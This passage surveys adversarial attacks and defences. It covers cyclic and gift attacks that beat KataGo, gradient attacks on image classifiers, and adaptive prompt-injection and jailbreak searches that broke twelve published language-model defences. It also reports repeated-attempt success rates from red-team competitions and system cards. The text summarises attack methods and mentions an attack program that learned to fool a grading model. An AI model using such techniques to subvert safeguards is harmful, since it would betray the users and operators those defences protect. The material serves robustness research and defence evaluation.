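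A win rate below 50% doesn't raise the bound at all, since a copy of KataGo would win half its games against KataGo. It can still reveal a serious flaw if the winner is otherwise a poor player. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest three further ways to judge a program:

- Human robustness: the program never loses a game that an ordinary player, taking over at the right moments, could reliably have won.
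- Training-compute robustness: the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games.
- Inference-compute robustness: how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve when it searches more.

### Training on hand-made positions

Tseng and colleagues used these ideas to test three defences. The table gives their results and earlier ones from Wang and colleagues. The adversaries always used 600 visits per move. The last column compares the computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, with that used to train the target.

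| Target | Adversary | Target's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no defence) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
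| | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Large-loop cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Large-loop cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Fresh cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Fresh cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
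| | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions with a cyclic attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a system trains on attacks found against it. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games when KataGo used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

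Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had been through a year of this training. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They also trained an adversary starting from an early version of the original adversary, one that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, to encourage it to find a different one. It won 91% of games at 512 visits using what is called the gift attack.

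In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, which a human player would not do. It then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule called superko forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which makes KataGo build a larger, longer loop. This adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

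This last attack took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of KataGo's training computation, but most of that went into the earlier adversaries it was built from. Adapting the attack to the new KataGo took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7%.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A defence that stops only the attacks in its training data might eventually stop all attacks if it is trained over enough rounds. Tseng and colleagues tested this with nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. The researchers then froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it.

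The defence worked well against known attacks. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. Over the nine rounds, the defence took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

After the ninth defence, another round of training produced an adversary that won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It was trained with 26% of the computation used to train the defended program. All the adversaries in the series used cyclic attacks, which differed mainly in the size and shape of the group inside the loop. These variations are minor to a person, and someone who can stop one of the attacks can almost certainly stop the rest.

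The last adversary had learned by attacking every earlier version of the defended program. To see how an outside attacker would do, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary from the same early starting point as the gift adversary, without using any of the intermediate versions. It used 5% of the target's training computation, found another cyclic attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A second new adversary, built from the original cyclic one with 9% of the target's computation, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

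These low win rates at 4,096 visits don't show that the defended KataGo is safe when it searches more, because the last adversary in the series won 42% of games when KataGo used 16 times as much search. Like the two new adversaries, it had trained only against opponents using up to 512 visits. More training might have helped the new adversaries, but progress is hard to predict. The original adversary barely improved for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding an attack that worked against opponents using many visits.

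The defended program also seems to have become weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the 2022 KataGo it started from won 66% of their games, a higher rate than any adversary in the table achieved against the defended program at that level of search. If 66% is accurate, the defended program has an exploitability of at least 0.16 even when its opponent plays ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues deliberately accepted some loss of strength by using a larger share of adversarial games than KataGo's developers did.

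### Why loops cause trouble

When the cyclic attack became public, Wu suggested that the design of KataGo's network might explain it. The network was convolutional, so it processed the board mainly in small neighbourhoods, and most information travelled from point to point over many layers. To count a group's liberties, the network might add up the liberties near each stone and pass the running total along the group. This works on a group that branches like a tree, but on a loop the total can travel round and include the same liberties again, so a loop with five liberties might look as if it had ten. KataGo would then not treat saving the group as urgent.

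Wu estimated that large loops of this kind matter in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so the network would gain little by learning a more complex method that handles them correctly. In his 2023 comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he said he was over 70% confident that this was broadly right. As evidence, he pointed out that editing the position to break the loop removes KataGo's misjudgement, even if the group inside stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues found that a few components in one layer of the network responded very differently when a single stone broke the loop, and that adversarial training changed the same components in a similar way.

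Wu had no firm view on whether a transformer, the design behind most language models, would have the same problem. A transformer can relate distant points directly instead of passing information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go using only games against itself. The original cyclic adversary, which had never faced it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

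The relative computation of 467% is high mainly because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The adversary's extra training took 409 GPU-days, or about 73% of that. The transformer was also weaker than KataGo. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it plays just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits, half the search it used in this test. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues mention another team's hybrid of the two designs, which did better on a set of cyclic positions but still misjudged some.

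The rarity of large loops is still a plausible cause, because both kinds of network learned from self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore positions that a different opponent would create. In a 2024 comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, Wu gave the compatible explanation that fights around a loop vary in the size of the loop, the number of eyes and the liberties of each group, among other things, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well. He expects any one adversary to find one or two of the many flaws, more or less by chance, and then stop searching. That would explain the series of slightly different cyclic attacks over the nine rounds.

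He considers the gift attack a separate problem. The board shape is common and nearly always harmless, and the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than the mistakes in cyclic attacks.

### What the defences achieved

Tseng and colleagues conclude that all three defences failed and that attackers have the advantage. A newly trained adversary won often against each defence, and none of the defended programs met the standard of human robustness. Human experts could also repeat several of the new attacks by hand. Once someone has found an attack and published the games, the next attacker may need no computation, so the computation needed to train an adversary protects a program only until the first attack succeeds.

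There is also good evidence that the defences helped. They stopped fixed attacks almost completely, including attacks that had been winning most of their games. They also made new attacks harder to find, at least when KataGo searched deeply. The original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits after 2,223 GPU-days of training, while the last adversary in the nine-round series won 59% after 7,337 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical.

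The compute figures aren't enough to determine how far KataGo is from that point. Each is an upper bound on what an attacker needs, because a better training method might get the same result with less compute. The figures also depend heavily on luck and on where training starts. The adversary that beat the May 2024 KataGo took 293 GPU-days of extra training, while the one that beat the older December 2023 version took 1,098. Tseng and colleagues think the longer run had a needlessly long training schedule and happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve.

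The defences work well against a player who copies a known attack that is already in KataGo's training data, but they are much weaker against someone who can use a few hundred GPU-days to find a new one. A developer who wants to find such attacks first has to run the search as well as train the defence, and in the nine-round experiment the search took about 95% of the compute. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or training programs against a range of opponents instead of only themselves. A program that kept learning while in use might also be harder to exploit than a frozen one.

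### Newer versions of KataGo

These results cover KataGo networks released between June 2022 and May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger type of network in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it because that would have required extra work on their software. In August 2026, KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier networks. Apparently no one has published tests of trained adversaries against any of these newer networks.

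The small transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained is a poor guide to KataGo's current networks because it was far weaker and had no adversarial training. In an All Things Go podcast interview, which Go Magic published in edited form, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it once misjudged, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. He expects that some unusual combination of a large loop and other features will still defeat it.

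## Published defences retested by attackers who know the design

KataGo's defences stopped the attacks its developers knew about but failed against new ones. Defences for image classifiers and language models have failed in a similar way. Developers often test them with static attacks, which are the same for every system. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, or watches how the system responds, and changes the attack accordingly. Many defences with almost perfect results against static attacks have failed against adaptive ones.

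### Small changes to an image

The problem is clearest for image classifiers, because researchers can define exactly which changes the attacker may make. They treat an image x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1 and add a change δ, on the condition that no value moves by more than a limit ε:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with ε = 8/255. Computers store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can move it by up to eight steps in either direction. The attacker tries to solve

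max L(f(x + δ), y), over all allowed δ

with the classifier f, correct label y and loss L as before. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change.

Nobody can try every change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with up to 17 settings each, so the number of combinations has about 3,800 digits. Attackers use the gradient instead, which gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. A standard attack repeats the step

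x′ ← clip(x′ + η · sign(∇L))

where x′ is the current image, ∇L is the gradient there, η is the step size, and "clip" brings back any value that has gone past the limit. As with any search for failures, the robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound.

### Defences that hide the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient is useless, even when damaging changes exist. Suppose a classifier computes the score 10(b − 0.5) from an image's brightness b alone, and answers "day" if the score is positive and "night" otherwise. A daytime picture has a brightness of 0.52, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.03. The gradient is useful here because it shows that lowering the brightness lowers the score. Lowering the brightness to 0.49 makes the score −0.1 and the answer wrong.

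Now suppose the developer adds a defence that rounds the brightness to the nearest multiple of 0.04 before classifying. Rounding leaves 0.52 unchanged, and very small changes in brightness no longer affect the score. The gradient is zero, so the attack never changes the input and the tester reports that the classifier is robust. But a brightness of 0.49 rounds to 0.48, which gives a score of −0.2 and the same wrong answer as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient and find the error immediately.

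Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on it. Their attacks broke six completely and one partly. By 2020, more developers were trying to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they chose to study. The developers had often used attacks that did not suit the defence.

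### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert time, and the results are hard to compare. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, instead ranks classifiers with a standard test called AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack calculates new changes to the images for each classifier, so it is a stronger test than a stored set of altered images, but it doesn't adjust its method to an unusual defence.

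RobustBench restricts which defences can enter. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation of its own while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences outside these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees. They also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders, partly because developers could tailor their defences to AutoAttack.

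A small example in the software's instructions shows how the attacks combine. A classifier labels 46 of 50 images correctly. The first attack fools it on 19 of these, and the second, run only on the remaining 27, fools it on one more. That leaves 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%, compared with 58% after a simpler gradient attack on the same images. Developers' own figures can be too high when they come from weaker attacks. One 2020 classifier had a reported robust accuracy of 58%, which AutoAttack reduced to 53.4%.

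The table gives the best robust accuracy in the RobustBench model collection, along with accuracy on unaltered images.

| Test | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Ordinary model, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | Not listed |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 59.7% | 78.6% | 0.0% |

The best CIFAR-10 result in the collection rose from 59.5% for models published in 2019 to 73.7% for those published in 2024. These gains are probably real, since the same demanding test was used throughout, but they may have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list in July 2026, none published after 2024.

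A perfect score may be impossible under these rules. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. A classifier can be marked wrong on such images even though the official label no longer fits them. The scores also apply only to the changes the test allows. On images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary classifier in the RobustBench collection scored 74.4%, while one trained to resist small pixel changes scored 31.1%.

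### Twelve defences for language models

Attacks on language models have no such limit, because an attacker can write any text. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get harmful content that the developer has trained the model not to produce. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working for its user.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of language-model defences had become worse than those for image classifiers a decade earlier, because developers were reusing old lists of attacks or running general-purpose attack programs with little compute. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve published defences of four types to test against attackers who adapted to them.

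| Type | How it works | Defences | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks untrusted text or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 99%, 95%, 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to screen text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90%, 94%, 90%, 71% |
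| Secret check | Runs a hidden test for signs of an injection | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100%, 95% |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. MetaSecAlign's, for example, was 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated office in which agents handle email, calendars, travel and similar tasks. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different tests and base models and chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence.

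All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of this loop:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internals to decide which words to replace. The researchers found this method unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- A reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write better attempts. For each case, the model had 32 sessions of five attempts, with feedback after each attempt.
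- An evolutionary search asks a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve on a varied pool of earlier attempts. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10, and the search stops after 800 queries to the target.
- Human attackers write and revise the text themselves. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo.

Against MELON, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the evolutionary search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no information about the defence and in 95% when it had a full description.

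The training defences failed in a similar way to KataGo. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of attacks had already failed for image classifiers. Only training that searched for new attacks at every step had made those classifiers robust, and only against the kind of change used in the search.

### What the defences added

A defence may have helped even if attacks on the defended system often succeed, so the success rate without the defence matters too. The next table compares some of the AgentDojo results for two models across 80 attack scenarios. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed when not under attack.

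| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Gemini tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence tested with it on that model would have appeared to stop every attack, whether or not it had any effect.

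The main result also depends on the model. On Gemini, no defence kept the adaptive search's success rate below 70%. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut it from 75% to 47%, a drop too large to be luck with 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would also succeed against GPT-5 Mini with a larger budget, but they did not test this. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. A filter that blocks so much harmless text would be hard to use in a product, and adjusting it to block less might remove the protection.

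### People against automated search

People beat every challenge in the competition. In 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A typical attacker is therefore no better than the search, but a large group is likely to include someone who finds an attack the search misses. The participants succeeded without being told which defence, if any, they were facing.

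The share of successful submissions is harder to interpret. With MELON, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the defence made successful attacks much rarer without eliminating them. With PromptGuard, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Different people may have taken part in the two challenges, or the attackers may have practised more by the time they faced the filter. Either explanation is more likely than the filter making attacks easier.

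### A second comparison

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences on AgentDojo with two smaller models. For each defence, they recorded the highest success rate among five static attacks and the highest among six adaptive ones. With Qwen3-4B, the average across defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

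Part of this increase has little to do with the defences, because the undefended Qwen model's worst result also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%. The choice of cases may contribute. The static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable on them. Running both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases would separate the effect of case selection from the effect of adaptive attacks.

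Averages over all the attacks give clearer evidence. The table shows them for Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard blocked nearly all the static attacks but gave no protection against the adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign still cut the adaptive attacks' success rate by more than half. Success rates also depend on the attacker as well as the defence. The highest rate against MetaSecAlign was 25% in this study and 96% in the earlier one, which used a much larger model and allowed the evolutionary search 800 queries instead of 200.

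RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. In its worst result, it failed in three of 40 cases (7.5%), which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%. It has not yet been tested against the kind of outside attack that broke the twelve earlier defences.

### PromptArmor's low rates

PromptArmor uses an ordinary language model to find any injected instructions in the material an agent is about to read, and then deletes them. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the developers' static tests, the defence lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 54.5% to zero when GPT-4.1 did the checking.

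Shi and colleagues then ran an adaptive test against an agent defended by PromptArmor. A program called AgentVigil generated attack templates, improved them using feedback from the defended agent, and kept the best five. These succeeded in 0.34% of cases. On an agent with no defence, the same five succeeded in only 37.0% of cases, while templates developed against that agent reached 70.5%, so the search against PromptArmor had apparently produced weak attacks. The 0.34% result could mean that PromptArmor is robust, or that AgentVigil was too limited to find attacks that would work. Its templates also had to work across many tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues searched separately for each scenario.

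An outside test of PromptArmor gave a somewhat higher attack success rate. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared defences on selected AgentDojo cases and on newly generated ones. No attack succeeded on the AgentDojo cases, even without a defence, because the agent used a recent model. On the new cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 7.5% with PromptArmor, which still let the agent complete 90% of its tasks. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. Attacks would then have succeeded seven times without a defence and three times with PromptArmor, a difference that chance could explain.

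Deciding between the developers' claims and the critics' would require running a strong search for attacks separately against each defence, with the same budget, and against the undefended system to check that the search works. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) follows much of this plan. Its researchers ran the same automated attacker several times on every version of a prompt, chose the best attack using 20 items, and measured its success on 60 others. Testing on new items keeps a lucky result during the search from inflating the final success rate.

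A retest also needs a strong enough attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that an attack from a public toolkit broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while the researchers' own adaptive attacker broke 6 with 25 queries. They also found that stronger attacking models lowered the measured robustness of the models they attacked. PromptArmor's 0.34% would be much more convincing if it came from a search that breaks most other defences.

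### Budgets, access and faulty graders

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, regardless of effort. This assumption may overstate the danger to a real product, whose owner can limit the number of attempts or notice a long series of failures. The researchers reply that a defence is not secure in the way good encryption is if an attacker can break it in a day with a cluster of graphics processors.

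The AgentDojo attacks rarely needed many queries. When the evolutionary search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. Searching beyond the first 100 to 200 queries usually added little.

A better reason for caution is that the search had access to the agent's output after each attempt and, for filters, the filter's confidence score. Someone who plants text on a web page usually sees neither. That person could practise on a private copy of the system only if the product's components are available. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unskilled attackers.

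Faulty grading can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is. The tests of jailbreak defences used a language model to judge whether a response was harmful, and an attack program can learn to fool the judge instead of the target. This happened during the attack on StruQ, where the program found repetitive text that scored highly without showing a real weakness, so the researchers checked all successful attacks by hand. AgentDojo's checks depend less on a model's judgement because they look at what the agent did, such as whether it sent a particular email. They still made mistakes in the competition, and human judges had to settle appeals. Participants had no reason to appeal when a failed attack was counted as a success, so appeals alone would correct only errors in the defence's favour.

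### Guarantees for image classifiers

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer. One of the best-known methods, which Croce and colleagues give as an example of a provable guarantee, is randomised smoothing, published by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that label, and p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change δ that satisfies

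√(Σ δᵢ²) < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guarantee covers all changes up to a distance of 0.32.

The method is slow because the system has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. If all n copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, this gives a guaranteed distance of 0.38 for 100 copies, 0.62 for 1,000 and 0.95 for 100,000. RobustBench allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8/255, which can move the image a distance of 1.74, so even 100,000 unanimous copies would not cover all the changes it allows. Adding more noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to classify.

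The proof guarantees only that the label stays the same, so it can certify a wrong answer. It also requires a measurable limit on the attacker's changes, which prompt injection doesn't have.

### Limiting what an agent can do

For agents, developers can get some guarantees from the design of the surrounding system. CaMeL, for example, plans the agent's actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction can't add a new action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of their study because most of the attacks would certainly have failed.

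The drawback is that the agent can't easily do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as following the instructions in a colleague's email. In the outside test that included PromptArmor, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of its tasks. He and colleagues also left CaMeL out of their comparison. They argue that a fair test needs tasks that an agent can complete only by using untrusted information, and checks that distinguish using that information from obeying instructions in it.

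Other designs restrict the agent's permissions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one of these, Progent, and found an average attack success rate of 4.2% with a standard attack and 2.6% with an adaptive one. The adaptive attack was probably not strong, since it did worse than the standard one, and the researchers warn that they used a single weak attack on one weak model.

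Ordinary program code can also check the model's output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from systems with nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits secrets that the developer can list in advance, but a rule that recognises every harmful email or payment is much harder to write.

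*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves that untrusted text can never authorise an action in its system, and no adaptive attack broke this rule. A separate defence, meant to stop untrusted text from influencing the model's answers, blocked 94% of static attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The attacks that succeeded changed the task or the format of the answer, for instance by making the model produce a translation the user hadn't asked for, but they gained no authority to act.

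## Repeated attacks on AI agents and the number of attempts

Developers and outside testers often report how well an AI agent resists prompt injection, the hidden instructions described in the previous section, as the success rate of a single attack. A low rate can be misleading because an attacker can usually try again.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants competed for money to make 22 agents break their rules in 44 scenarios. They submitted about 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 (roughly 3%) succeeded. The organisers then ran a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, and nearly every model broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable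 models were not reliably harder to attack.

Some of these attacks were not prompt injections in the sense above. In one, the attacker was the user, who got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. The 3% is an average over the attacks the participants chose to try, so it depends on their skill and on how long they kept attacking the hardest agents.

### Two systems that fail 1% of the time

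Suppose that a single attack succeeds 1% of the time against both system A and system B. In system A, every task has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A task survives 100 attempts with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the attacker breaks 63% of the tasks. In system B, 1% of the tasks fail every time and the rest never fail, so the attacker has still broken only 1% of them after 100 attempts.

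In general, if a task fails each attempt with probability p, the share of tasks broken within k attempts is

S(k) = E[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

where E is the average over tasks. The table adds a system C, in which one task in ten has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt and the others never fail.

| Attempts per task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 6.5% |
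| 100 | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

If m is the average success rate of a single attempt and S(k) is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, S(k) can lie anywhere between m and 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. It reaches the upper limit when all tasks are equally vulnerable, and any inequality between tasks lowers it. The single-attempt rate therefore cannot predict how often repeated attacks will succeed, so a tester has to attack each task repeatedly and record the results for each one. The upper limit assumes that later attempts are no better than the first, so an attacker who learns from failures can exceed it.

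The difference also matters to an attacker who tries only once per person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, whose owners all ask their agents for a summary. With system A, about ten agents would obey the email. With system B, there is a 1% chance that all thousand would obey it and a 99% chance that none would.

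### Success within 15 attempts

Anthropic and OpenAI published results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark in September 2026. Gray Swan built it from attacks submitted to its later competitions, keeping those that worked on many models. The version Anthropic used has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in which an agent writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaked data or unauthorised payments.

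| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These rates grow almost as fast as system A's. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, Opus 5's rate would reach about 5.8% after 15 attempts and Fable 5's about 8.6%. But the attacks are static, so later attempts don't build on earlier ones.

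OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 15-attempt attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,810 attacks from the same series of competitions. Among other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

In OpenAI's own test, the share of queries in which the model resisted an injection also rose, from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. With an attack success rate of 0.21% per query, an attacker could break anywhere from 0.21% to 19% of tasks within 100 attempts, even without learning from earlier attempts. The test used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had also used to train Astra. The result may therefore be better evidence of how Astra resists a familiar attacker than a new one, as was the case with KataGo's record against known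 adversaries.

### An attacker with 200 attempts

For a harder test, Anthropic used Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer models in the same scenarios. Gray Swan later built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks.

The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios out of 40 in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models could reason before acting. The probes in the last column are an extra safeguard that checks what the agent's tools return and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction.

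| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The results for the earlier Shade fall between systems A and B. Shade's success rate on Opus 5 was 2.68% per attempt. If all 40 scenarios were equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would break practically all of them, but Shade broke 27. On Sonnet 5, where the rate was 0.3%, equal vulnerability would mean about 18 broken scenarios, and Shade broke 7. A few weak scenarios account for much of each single-attempt rate. Even so, it would be hard to guess from Sonnet 5's rate that a persistent attacker would succeed in more than a sixth of the scenarios.

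Changing the attacker affected the attack success rate more than changing the model did. On the same scenarios, the rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the first attacker to 90.93% with the second. Opus 5 appeared more robust than Fable 5.1 in the first test but less robust in the second. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in both tests.

The probes' value depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. On Fable 5.1, they cut the stronger Shade's successful attempts by more than three-quarters but fully protected only two of the 38 scenarios it had broken without them. The benefit is large only if someone notices the first few failed attacks. Anthropic considers the test much easier for attackers than real conditions, where they usually can't practise on the exact system and risk detection with every attempt.

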